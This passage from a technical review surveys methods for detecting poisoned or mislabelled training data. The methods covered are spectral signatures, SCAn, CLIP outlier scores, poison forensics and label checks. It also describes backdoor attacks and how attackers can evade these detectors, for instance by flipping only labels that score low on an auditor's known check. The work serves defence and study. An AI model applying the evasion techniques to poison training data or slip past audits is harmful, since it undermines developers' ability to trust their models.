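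Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE on the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, with 1,500 wrong labels in CIFAR-10. SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class, and the model was then retrained. Attack success fell from 99.7% to about 1% for trucks classified as deer, close to the 1.7% that Jha and colleagues had reported, but only from 94.7% to 51.3% for dogs classified as cats.

Knowing the affected class would help a great deal. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 examples with the highest SPECTRE scores in the whole dog-and-cat dataset, 2,372 of them were outside the class that contained nearly all the wrong labels, and recall was 23%. Deleting the same number inside that class gave a recall of 80.5%. SPECTRE fits each class separately, so scores from different classes are not directly comparable.

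SCAn, published by Tang and colleagues in 2021, asks whether a class looks more like one group or two. It treats each embedding as the centre of a group plus some individual variation, and it assumes that this variation has the same covariance in every class. The auditor estimates the covariance from a small set of trusted clean examples. For each class, the auditor then fits a model with one centre and a model with two, and compares how probable the two models make the data:

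$$J = 2\left(\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{two}} - \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{one}}\right)$$

Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so a positive $J$ is not suspicious in itself. The auditor looks for a class whose $J$ is far higher than the others'. This works best when the attacker has altered only one or two classes, because an attack on most of the classes would make a high $J$ seem normal.

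| Method | Sign of tampering | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Examples far out along the most variable direction | An upper limit on the number of altered examples |
| Activation clustering | A small or well-separated second cluster | A rule for when a cluster is suspicious |
| SPECTRE | Examples far out after rescaling | An estimate of the number of altered examples |
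| SCAn | A class that fits two groups much better than one | A small set of clean examples |

All four methods normally use embeddings from a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam found that using a frozen encoder instead, which the attacker could not influence, can remove the trace. In the attack on dogs and cats, activation clustering separated wrong labels from right ones within the target class with an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's embeddings. On embeddings from DINOv2, a public image encoder, the AUROC was 0.122, far below the 0.5 expected from random scoring. The two clusters contained 47.7% and 52.3% of the class, so their sizes could not be used to identify the wrong labels. The separation arose because the poisoned model had learned the attack, which DINOv2 could not do because it was not trained on the labels.

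### Attacks that leave no separate cluster

Some attacks create little separation between altered and clean images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the altered images had correct labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures found none of them in most pairs of classes, even though the researchers limited the search to the correct class and allowed the method to flag 135 images when only 100 were altered. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 of the altered ones, so the altered images probably lay near the middle of the class along the chosen direction, like the example at (4, 0).

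Detection can also fall sharply when the trigger is a natural object. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested spectral signatures on several kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10 images marked with a yellow square, precision was 95.3% and recall was 92.4%. On photographs of faces where the trigger was a pair of glasses, precision was 43.2% and recall was 67.4%. On a clean-label attack against a malware detector, precision was 2.1% and recall was 15.1%.

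An attacker can also deliberately prevent separation, a finding Dey and Islam attribute to Qi and colleagues. Such attacks generally keep the trigger from dominating the model's decision, so the embedding of an altered example still reflects its ordinary content and lies among ordinary examples. All four methods depend on a visible difference between the groups, so switching between them offers little protection. TaCT, an attack that Tang and colleagues designed alongside SCAn, has a similar effect on older methods. Its trigger works only on inputs from particular classes, so the model cannot rely on the trigger alone.

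Altered examples that can't be separated from ordinary ones in a model's embeddings may still differ elsewhere. Shan and colleagues confirmed that TaCT made the two inseparable in the embeddings, but could still separate them by estimating how each example had affected the model's parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues' method doesn't need altered examples to form a separate cluster either, because it looks for the feature with the strongest effect on the model's output. Such methods make evasion harder by changing what the attacker has to disguise, but an attacker who knows what is being measured can try to disguise that too.

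### Local density in image-and-caption data

Collections of images and captions need a different approach because they have no classes to search one by one. CLIP, a widely used type of model, learns from such collections by moving the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of other pairs further apart. Poisoning as little as 0.01% of the training data can plant a backdoor in CLIP, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10%, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025).

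Their method compares how crowded an image's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' neighbourhoods are. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

The score is about 1 in an evenly crowded region. If an image is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour, while each of its neighbours is 0.3 from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 3.

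Altered images share a trigger, so they lie close to one another and far from the rest. In the full dataset, their nearest neighbours would be other altered images, so their surroundings might seem crowded. Huang and colleagues avoid this by finding each image's 16 nearest neighbours within a random batch of 2,048 pairs. If 0.01% of the data is altered, a batch contains 0.2 altered images on average, so nearly all of an altered image's neighbours are ordinary and distant.

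When 10% of the data was altered, or about 205 images per batch, the AUROC for a small patch trigger fell to 0.63. Raising the number of neighbours to 256 brought it back to almost 1. Batch size does not fully explain the drop, because the AUROC with 16 neighbours was still above 0.99 when 5% of the data was altered, or about 100 images per batch.

The main experiments used the 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M that the researchers could still download. They planted various backdoors, trained a CLIP model on each poisoned dataset and scored the images. They then removed the 10% with the highest scores and trained again from scratch. The table gives results for a variant of SLOF that adjusts for the local dimensionality of the embeddings.

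| Attack | Share altered | Attack success before | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.971 | 11.45% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.996 | 0.27% | 9.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 0.988 | 4.30% | 15.0% |
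| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | above 0.999 | 0.06% | 0% |

These are strong results for such rare poison, but an auditor would still have to discard or check many ordinary images. In the first row, the poison makes up 0.01% of the dataset, or about 230 pairs. Catching 95% of them would also flag about 6,400 ordinary pairs, so about one in 30 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

The defence stopped the clean-label attack in the second row without finding every altered example. Catching 95% of the roughly 1,600 altered pairs would have required removing more than 10% of the data, so the 10% cut must have left at least 80 of them. Attacks with a photo filter or several triggers were harder to eliminate. The researchers' claim that removing 5% is enough seems too optimistic, since a 10% cut left attack success at 15%. Adding a second training objective, which also compares images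 with one another, reduced the success rate to 0.2%.

Removing a tenth of the data barely affected ordinary performance. For the patch attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Both figures are low because the training set was small for this kind of model. Many of the removed images were probably useless, such as placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

The choice of model matters more. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. With a vision transformer, the AUROC for the clean-label attack was only 0.71, although that attack succeeded just 19% of the time. The researchers suggest cleaning the data with the ResNet and then training whatever model the developer wants. On a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M, the AUROC was above 0.99 for most attacks but about 0.90 for the clean-label one.

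Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving the attacker control over training and adding a penalty for high outlier scores among the altered images. Detection improved slightly, perhaps because the penalty affected only the neighbours in each training batch, while the auditor drew new ones. The attacker kept the same patch trigger, so the test does not show how well the method detects altered images designed to blend in, like those Qi and colleagues used against classifiers.

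The researchers then ran the method on the unaltered dataset and inspected the images with the highest scores. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the data, more than enough for a deliberate backdoor, but there was no sign that anyone had planted them to change a model.

To test whether the pictures acted as a backdoor, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make any image match the birthday-cake caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet pictures, 92.4% matched the caption in their own model. A similar pattern worked 98.9% of the time in a public OpenCLIP model. For comparison, patterns found the same way for "great white shark" worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time, respectively.

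This is good evidence that the cake caption has an unusually strong effect, but the comparison is not quite fair because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. The pictures' role in the public model is also less certain, because that model was trained on Conceptual 12M, not on the dataset in which the researchers had found the 798 pictures.

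### Working back from a known failure

All of these searches have to find a suspicious group without knowing what the attack does. If somebody has already noticed a wrong answer, investigators can narrow the search to the training examples that caused it. Shan and colleagues' method for doing this, called poison forensics, starts from one misclassified input $x_a$ and the label $y_a$ that the model gave it.

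The method first estimates how each training example affected the model. It calculates how the final layer's parameters would have to change for the model to give every class equal probability on that example. Examples from which the model learned similar things should require similar changes. K-means then divides the examples into two clusters based on these changes.

Next, the investigators test whether a cluster is harmless. They adjust the model so that it forgets the cluster but keeps its performance on the rest of the data. With $F$ for the original model, $F^-$ for the adjusted one and $L$ for the loss, a cluster counts as harmless if

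$$L(F(x_a), y_a) \geq L(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

If forgetting a cluster does not make the model less confident in the wrong answer, the investigators treat the cluster as harmless and set it aside. They then divide the remaining examples again and repeat the process until they can't remove any more. The examples that remain are the suspected poison.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the yellow square, the average loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Forgetting a harmless cluster reduced the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence. Forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence, a difference large enough to make the two kinds of cluster easy to tell apart.

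The researchers repeated each experiment with 1,000 misclassified inputs. The first four attacks in the table use wrong labels and the others correct ones.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimised trigger | VGGFace photographs | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Glasses | Face photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% |
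| Bullseye Polytope, one chosen image | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, one chosen image | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew, one chosen image | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew, one chosen image | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware trigger | Malware files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Forensics improves on spectral signatures most in the glasses and malware experiments, where the older method did badly. The few altered examples that forensics missed seem to have mattered little. In the glasses experiment, leaving them out of the training data reduced attack success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen altered examples.

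The method depends on grouping examples because a single altered example may have hardly any effect on its own. The researchers also tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example separately, but precision and recall stayed below 69% even on CIFAR-10.

The researchers tested several ways an attacker might hide from the investigation. In one, they redesigned the altered face photographs so that their estimated effects on the model resembled those of ordinary photographs. The investigation's precision and recall stayed above 95%. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and to zero with further disguise, so hiding this way seems to weaken the attack.

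The main attacks that used wrong labels altered 10% of the training data, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would find 250 altered documents among a million. For rare poison, the method does have one advantage over activation clustering, because it does not need to isolate the altered examples in one step. It only needs to keep them together while it removes the others. If each step removed half of the remaining documents, 12 steps would reduce a million documents to about 250. But the altered documents would have to stay together each time, and one wrong decision about a cluster could discard them all.

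A stored record of every training example can speed up such an investigation. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) presents one for organisations that train a model together but do not want to show each other their data. Each organisation sends encrypted data, which a protected part of the processor decrypts for training. This keeps the data private but also prevents anyone from looking through it for poisoned examples.

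After training, the CalTrain system stores four items for each example: its embedding, its label, the organisation that supplied it and a cryptographic hash. The researchers call the embedding a fingerprint, although it describes one example rather than a dataset. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system computes the embedding of the user's input and finds the closest stored embeddings with the same label. Investigators then request those examples from the organisations that supplied them, and use the hashes to check that the examples they receive are the ones used in training.

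Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone with the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a photograph of the director Ridley Scott with the trigger, the nine nearest training images were all poisoned. For one of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, six were poisoned and three were women's faces wrongly labelled as Buckley in the original dataset. The researchers then checked the 1,000 images listed under Buckley's name and found that 49.7% were correct, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled and the rest were no longer online.

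The searches found real problems in the data, but the paper reports examples rather than precision or recall. Its claim to identify poisoned data accurately is therefore much less well supported than the results of Shan and colleagues. The lookup also relies on the same kind of embedding that TaCT was designed to confuse.

Neither system can begin until somebody notices a wrong answer and suspects the training data. With a backdoor, this may not happen until the attacker has used the trigger. Shan and colleagues showed that their method can help determine whether the training data is at fault. In tests on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that fooled an unpoisoned model, it never wrongly identified the training data as the cause. They warn, however, that an attacker might construct a misclassified input that leads investigators to an innocent supplier, and recommend that a person confirm the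 result before anyone acts on it.

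## Experiments that check labels against content

An auditor can check labels before training, long before there is a wrong answer to investigate. The auditor scores each example by how badly its label fits its content, so a single truck labelled "deer" can stand out even if there are no similar cases around it. But the score is the same whether the label is an honest annotator's mistake or deliberate.

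### Three ways to score a label

The simplest check compares an example's label with the labels of the examples most like it. The auditor finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of example $i$ by their embeddings, written $N_k(i)$, and calculates the share whose label differs from its own label $\tilde{y}_i$:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i]$$

A truck labelled "deer" scores 0.95 if 19 of its 20 nearest neighbours have other labels. A natural cut-off is 0.5, which flags every example whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours. With 20 neighbours, only 21 scores are possible, so many examples tie.

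The prototype margin compares an example with the average of each class instead. Let $f_i$ be the example's embedding and $\mu_c$ the average embedding of the examples labelled $c$, both scaled to length 1. Their product $f_i \cdot \mu_c$ is then a similarity, with 1 for a perfect match, and the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c \, (f_i \cdot \mu_c) - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde{y}_i}$$

A truck labelled "deer" might have a similarity of 0.7 to the average truck and 0.3 to the average deer, which gives a margin of 0.4. An example that is most similar to the average of its labelled class scores 0. The averages depend on the labels being checked, so trucks mislabelled as deer shift the deer average towards trucks. Dey and Islam reduce this effect by discarding the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculating the average.

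Confident learning also takes account of which classes people tend to confuse. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate from a classifier's predictions how often each label stands for another. The auditor splits the data into parts, trains on all but one and predicts the labels of the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives each example a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$:

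$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$

An example counts as a member of class $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes wins, and if it reaches none, the auditor leaves it out of the count. Take ten pictures, six labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog":

| Picture | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counts as |
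|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | neither |
| 6 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 9 | dog | 0.35 | 0.65 | neither |
| 10 | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | neither |

The cat threshold is the average of the first six cat probabilities, 0.75, and the dog threshold is the average of the last four dog probabilities, 0.70. Picture 6 counts as a dog despite its label. Picture 10 looks slightly more like a cat, but its cat probability of 0.60 is below the cat threshold, so the method does not treat its label as an error. A rule based on the classifier's top guess would have flagged it. Separate thresholds help when a classifier is generally more confident about one class than another.

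Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of examples labelled $i$ that count as $j$. The auditor scales each row of counts up to the number of examples with that label, which allows for the uncounted ones, and divides by the total $n$:

$$\hat{Q}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}} \cdot \frac{n_i}{n}$$

| Label | Count as cats | Count as dogs | Cats after scaling | Dogs after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (6 pictures) | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
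| Dog (4 pictures) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An estimated 1.2 labels in ten, or 12%, are wrong. All of the errors are dogs labelled "cat", which means one "cat" label in five is wrong. The auditor can flag picture 6 directly, or use the estimate to decide how many of the worst-fitting labels to remove.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the label errors, provided the classifier's own mistakes stay within certain limits. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so that every dog is equally likely to be labeled "cat". An attacker who chooses which dogs to mislabel violates that assumption.

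### How many labels are wrong without an attack

An auditor needs to know how common honest mistakes are to judge how suspicious a wrong label is. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets. They showed each flagged example to five paid workers, except in QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, where they used a random sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The table gives results for seven of the ten test sets.

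| Test set | Flags checked | Confirmed errors | Share of flags confirmed | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
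| Amazon Reviews (text) | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across all ten sets, the workers confirmed about half of the flags, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The share of correct flags tends to be lowest where labels are cleanest, because the classifier's mistakes then outnumber the annotators'. Some false flags were unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 poorly match those that people recognise.

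These rates are lower limits because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, a full review roughly doubled the figure. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) sets aside the uncertain cases and calculates an error rate of 11.1% from the same annotations but 15.7% from an older relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the error rate depends partly on who judges the labels. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. Guo compared its test labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that 0.8% were wrong.

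At ImageNet's error rate of 11.1%, a million labelled images would contain about 111,000 accidental errors. If somebody then deliberately flipped another 250 labels, even a perfect check would flag more than 400 accidental errors for every deliberate one. All of these measurements come from test and validation sets, and training sets may have higher or lower error rates.

Flagging a label only when many models reject it makes the flags more reliable but misses more errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels on the validation images. All 66 rejected the labels of 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had wrong labels. By the same figures, this test caught only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. A single older classifier rejected the labels of a quarter of the images. Of those, 28% had wrong labels, so it caught roughly 60% of the errors.

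Labels can also be missing. In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object and name its class. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated images from four standard collections. In COCO, one of the four, the number of missing boxes was 44.1% of the original number, whereas only 0.7% of the original boxes had the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were small, and some omissions reflect the collections' own rules about what to label. The three scores above apply only to existing labels, so they would not detect boxes that an attacker had deleted, and a few hundred deletions would be hard to notice among 16,000 boxes missing for other reasons.

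The same study found that error-finding methods that did well on artificial mistakes did much worse on real ones. An earlier paper, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025), reports that even the best methods missed up to 66% of real errors. A check that finds labels flipped by researchers may therefore miss many honest errors.

### Patterns that suggest tampering

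Wrong labels reveal little about intent individually, but a pattern of them can reveal more. Honest mistakes depend mostly on how hard the content is to recognise, while an attacker's changes depend on which records the attacker could reach and which errors the attacker wants the model to make. The attacker's changes may therefore come from one supplier, one annotator's account or a few days of work, and mostly turn one class into another.

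Suppose annotators usually get 1% of labels wrong, and one of them has labelled 2,000 pictures. An auditor would expect about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.4 if mistakes are independent, so 60 errors would be nine standard deviations too many. But mistakes often aren't independent, because one annotator may have had all the blurred pictures, so the auditor should compare people who labelled the same examples.

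Honest errors can also cluster. Volkov and colleagues gave each annotator groups of related classes and kept a shared table of definitions. They point out that a wrong definition in the table would affect every image of that class. The resulting errors would share a direction and perhaps come from the same annotator in the same week, as an attacker's might.

The direction of label errors is most informative when people would be unlikely to make those errors by accident. In one of the attacks that Dey and Islam studied, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". If 0.8% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are wrong, the set contains about 400 honest errors, and few people would mistake a truck for a deer. In another attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". People do confuse dogs with cats,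 so the auditor would have to rely on the number of errors there. Honest errors can also go mostly in one direction. For example, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile".

The same errors can also make up a small share of one class and a large share of another. In Dahme's vehicle recordings, the relabelled trucks were about a quarter of the training trucks but less than 1% of the recordings labelled "car", so an auditor who checked a sample of "car" labels would probably see nothing unusual. Dahme recommends tabulating errors by class but did not test this. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 training trucks in the largest attack, although there were only about 182.

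Neither study tested patterns by supplier, annotator or date. An attacker with several accounts could also spread the changes thinly enough that no single account looked unusual.

### The same check in different embeddings

Dey and Islam ran the most direct test of label checks against a label-only attack. They used the same CIFAR-10 attacks as in their test of SPECTRE, with 3% of the labels flipped, and changed only the embeddings. For dogs relabelled as cats, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 on embeddings from a small network trained on the flipped labels, barely better than random scoring. On embeddings from DINOv2, the frozen encoder that made activation clustering fail, the AUROC was 0.967.

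The poisoned network does badly because training forces it to fit the flipped labels. It learns to classify certain dogs as cats by moving their embeddings in among those of the cats, so their neighbours are also labelled "cat". DINOv2 was not trained on the labels, so its embeddings of those dogs stay among those of other dogs. Activation clustering gave the opposite result because it ignores labels.

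Dey and Islam tested whether the check failed because of the flipped labels or because a small network trained on ten classes produces poor embeddings. When they trained the same network on correct labels, the AUROC rose to 0.995, which shows that the flipped labels caused the failure. An auditor couldn't use that version, since anyone with correct labels doesn't need the check.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precise the flags are at different levels of recall. Random scoring would give about 0.03, the share of flipped labels. The table uses the trimmed version of the prototype check.

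| Source of the embeddings | Neighbour check, trucks to deer | Neighbour check, dogs to cats | Prototype check, trucks to deer | Prototype check, dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the embeddings mattered more than changing the check. A larger version of DINOv2 did better still.

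### How many good images a check costs

Deleting flagged examples also removes some with correct labels. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the attack on trucks, the prototype check deleted 1,419 images, of which 69 had correct labels. SPECTRE ran without information about which class was affected, so it had to remove a fifth of every class. It deleted 10,000 images, of which 8,555 had correct labels.

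The comparison is a little unfair to SPECTRE. Its 10,000 deletions included 1,445 of the 1,500 flipped labels (96%), and slightly fewer deletions might have been enough to catch 90%. But that would not eliminate a difference of more than a hundredfold. Ranking images by the poisoned network's loss, a common way to find bad labels, did even worse, deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the flipped labels.

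The attack on dogs was harder to detect. To catch 90% of the flipped labels, the prototype check had to remove 2,082 correctly labelled images. SPECTRE caught only 84.9% even after removing half of every class. If SPECTRE had been given the class that contained the flipped labels, it would have been roughly competitive, catching 82.8% of them while removing 1,739 correctly labelled images.

The attack on trucks led to the loss of 69 correctly labelled images, or 0.14% of all those with correct labels. At that rate, a dataset of a million labelled examples with 250 flipped labels would produce about 1,400 false flags, and roughly one flag in seven would mark a flipped label. At the rate for dogs and cats, there would be about 43,000 false flags, and only one flag in 200 would mark a flipped label.

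An auditor can't stop at exactly 90% recall without knowing which labels are wrong. Dey and Islam therefore also set the number of deletions by a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. They counted the images whose labels differ from those of most of their 20 neighbours, then deleted that many images using the prototype check's ranking. This removed between 5% and 6% of the data for the two attacks described above. After retraining, the results for all four attacks were as follows.

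| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after the prototype check | Images that could change label unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Cars to trucks | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cats to dogs | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dogs to cats | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

Part of the 24.3% in the last row is normal error, because a network trained on correct labels also classifies about 6% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Ordinary accuracy recovered to 92.2% in the first attack and 91.9% in the last, close to the 92.6% for a network trained on clean labels.

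The last column may explain the difference. It counts the images in the original class that could take the attacker's label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. In DINOv2's features, 265 dogs have mostly cats as neighbours, so the check does not flag them when they are labelled as cats. No truck has mostly deer as neighbours. This explanation fits the difference between a count of zero and the higher counts, but the result was the same with 72 such images as with 265. On CIFAR-10, 29 of the 90 possible attack directions have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of them.

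### Detection scores that favour the wrong check

For a fair comparison between checks, Dey and Islam let each one delete the same number of images and then retrained the network. These are the results for dogs relabelled as cats, with every check using DINOv2:

| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
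| Prototype margin, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

An auditor who chose by AUROC would pick the neighbour check and reject the prototype check, which gave by far the best protection. AUROC measures ordering across the whole ranking, but the auditor deletes only the top 2,700 or so of the 50,000 images. Ties add to the problem for the neighbour check, because 156 images share its maximum score and their order is arbitrary.

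AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and is correctly higher for the prototype check here. But it can also mislead, since it is slightly higher for confident learning than for the neighbour check, although the attack worked more often after confident learning. Neither score reflects which flipped labels matter most to the backdoor. Researchers can measure attack success directly by retraining the model, but only if they know the trigger.

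### An attacker who knows the check

The ranking of the checks changed when Dey and Islam gave the attacker the auditor's encoder and scoring code. The attacker could calculate each image's score in advance and flip a label only if the score would stay below a chosen limit. When the attacker targeted the prototype check for dogs and cats, that check found 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of them.

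Taken alone, that comparison is biased towards the neighbour check because the attacker was not trying to evade it. But the neighbour check was also harder to evade. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could keep 579 flips under the limit on the prototype score, but only five on the neighbour score. The prototype margin varies smoothly, so an attacker can look for dogs that are slightly more cat-like than average. To pass the neighbour check, a dog needs many neighbours labelled "cat", and few dogs have them.

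Hiding the attack also weakened it. After the auditor deleted 5% of the data, the attack designed to evade the prototype check worked about 24% of the time, and the one designed to evade the neighbour check worked about 14% of the time. Deletion had reduced both rates by only four or five percentage points, so even with no check, the disguised attacks would have worked less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the original. For trucks and deer, avoiding the highest neighbour scores was enough to reduce attack success from 99.9% to 1.7%, because almost no truck could pass as a deer.

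Switching to a check the attacker had not adapted to did not clearly help. When the attack was designed to evade the prototype check, the neighbour check caught 45% of the flipped labels and the prototype check caught 28%, but the retrained networks differed by only about two points, too little to distinguish from chance with three training runs. The remaining flips were apparently enough to preserve most of the attack's remaining effect. Relabelling suspicious images or giving them less weight might work better than deleting them, but Dey and Islam did not try either.

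Their attacker was also limited, since it could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, and it did not redesign the attack to evade the check. A stronger attacker might keep more of the backdoor while hiding equally well.

The study is a recent preprint about one small dataset, one network and one working trigger. The researchers drew no conclusions from a second trigger because it worked only 32.4% of the time. DINOv2 already suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. Assigning each test image the label of its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's embeddings is right 96.3% of the time. The checks depend on the encoder grouping images by class, which it might do less neatly on medical scans or satellite pictures. A convincing control experiment supports the finding about embeddings, which probably extends to other image collections, though the exact savings may not.

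### Clean-label attacks and independent relabelling

A clean-label attack, such as the one with distorted pictures of birds, leaves no wrong labels for the three scores to detect. If the encoder still recognises an altered bird, most of the image's neighbours are labelled "bird", so its disagreement score is near zero. Its closest prototype is then the average bird, so its margin is exactly zero. About 92% of the images in Dey and Islam's experiments, or some 46,000, also had a margin of zero, so the margin would not distinguish the altered bird from them. Confident learning would count it as correctly labelled.

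This conclusion follows from the formulas. Dey and Islam tested only label-only attacks, so their experiments do not measure how many clean-label examples would pass in practice, and some might fail. Deep k-NN, which Peri and colleagues designed for clean-label attacks, applies the neighbour test to a trained model's embeddings. It can work when the attacker distorts a picture so strongly that the model represents it as another class. For example, if the model places a picture of a frog among aeroplanes, the picture's label differs from its neighbours' labels. An encoder unaffected by the distortion would place the picture among other frogs, where it would pass the neighbour test. Using a frozen encoder, which helps so much against flipped labels, could therefore make clean-label attacks harder to detect.

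An auditor can also have people relabel the content without seeing the original labels. If the developer then trains on the new labels, an attack that changes only labels fails even if nobody has identified any of the flipped labels, provided the attacker does not control the new annotators. Relabelling also finds errors that automated checks miss. Guo had one person relabel a sample from ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that an image classifier had got wrong, without seeing the existing labels. By this person's labels, 10% of the existing ones were wrong, whereas two models used as judges found only 4%.

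The annotators need to work without seeing a suggested label. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that unsure annotators tended to accept the class they were shown, although the effect varied between collections and was weak or absent in one. An auditor who asks "is this a deer?" may therefore lead annotators to confirm an attacker's label. Asking more people does not help if they all share a misconception. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, a snake most people can't tell apart from it. They settled the question by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. For such fine distinctions, they cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

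Models can help people notice what they overlooked. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier test in which annotators reconsidered difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs. They accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time, so the suggestions were useful, but replacing the annotators with the model would have introduced many new errors.

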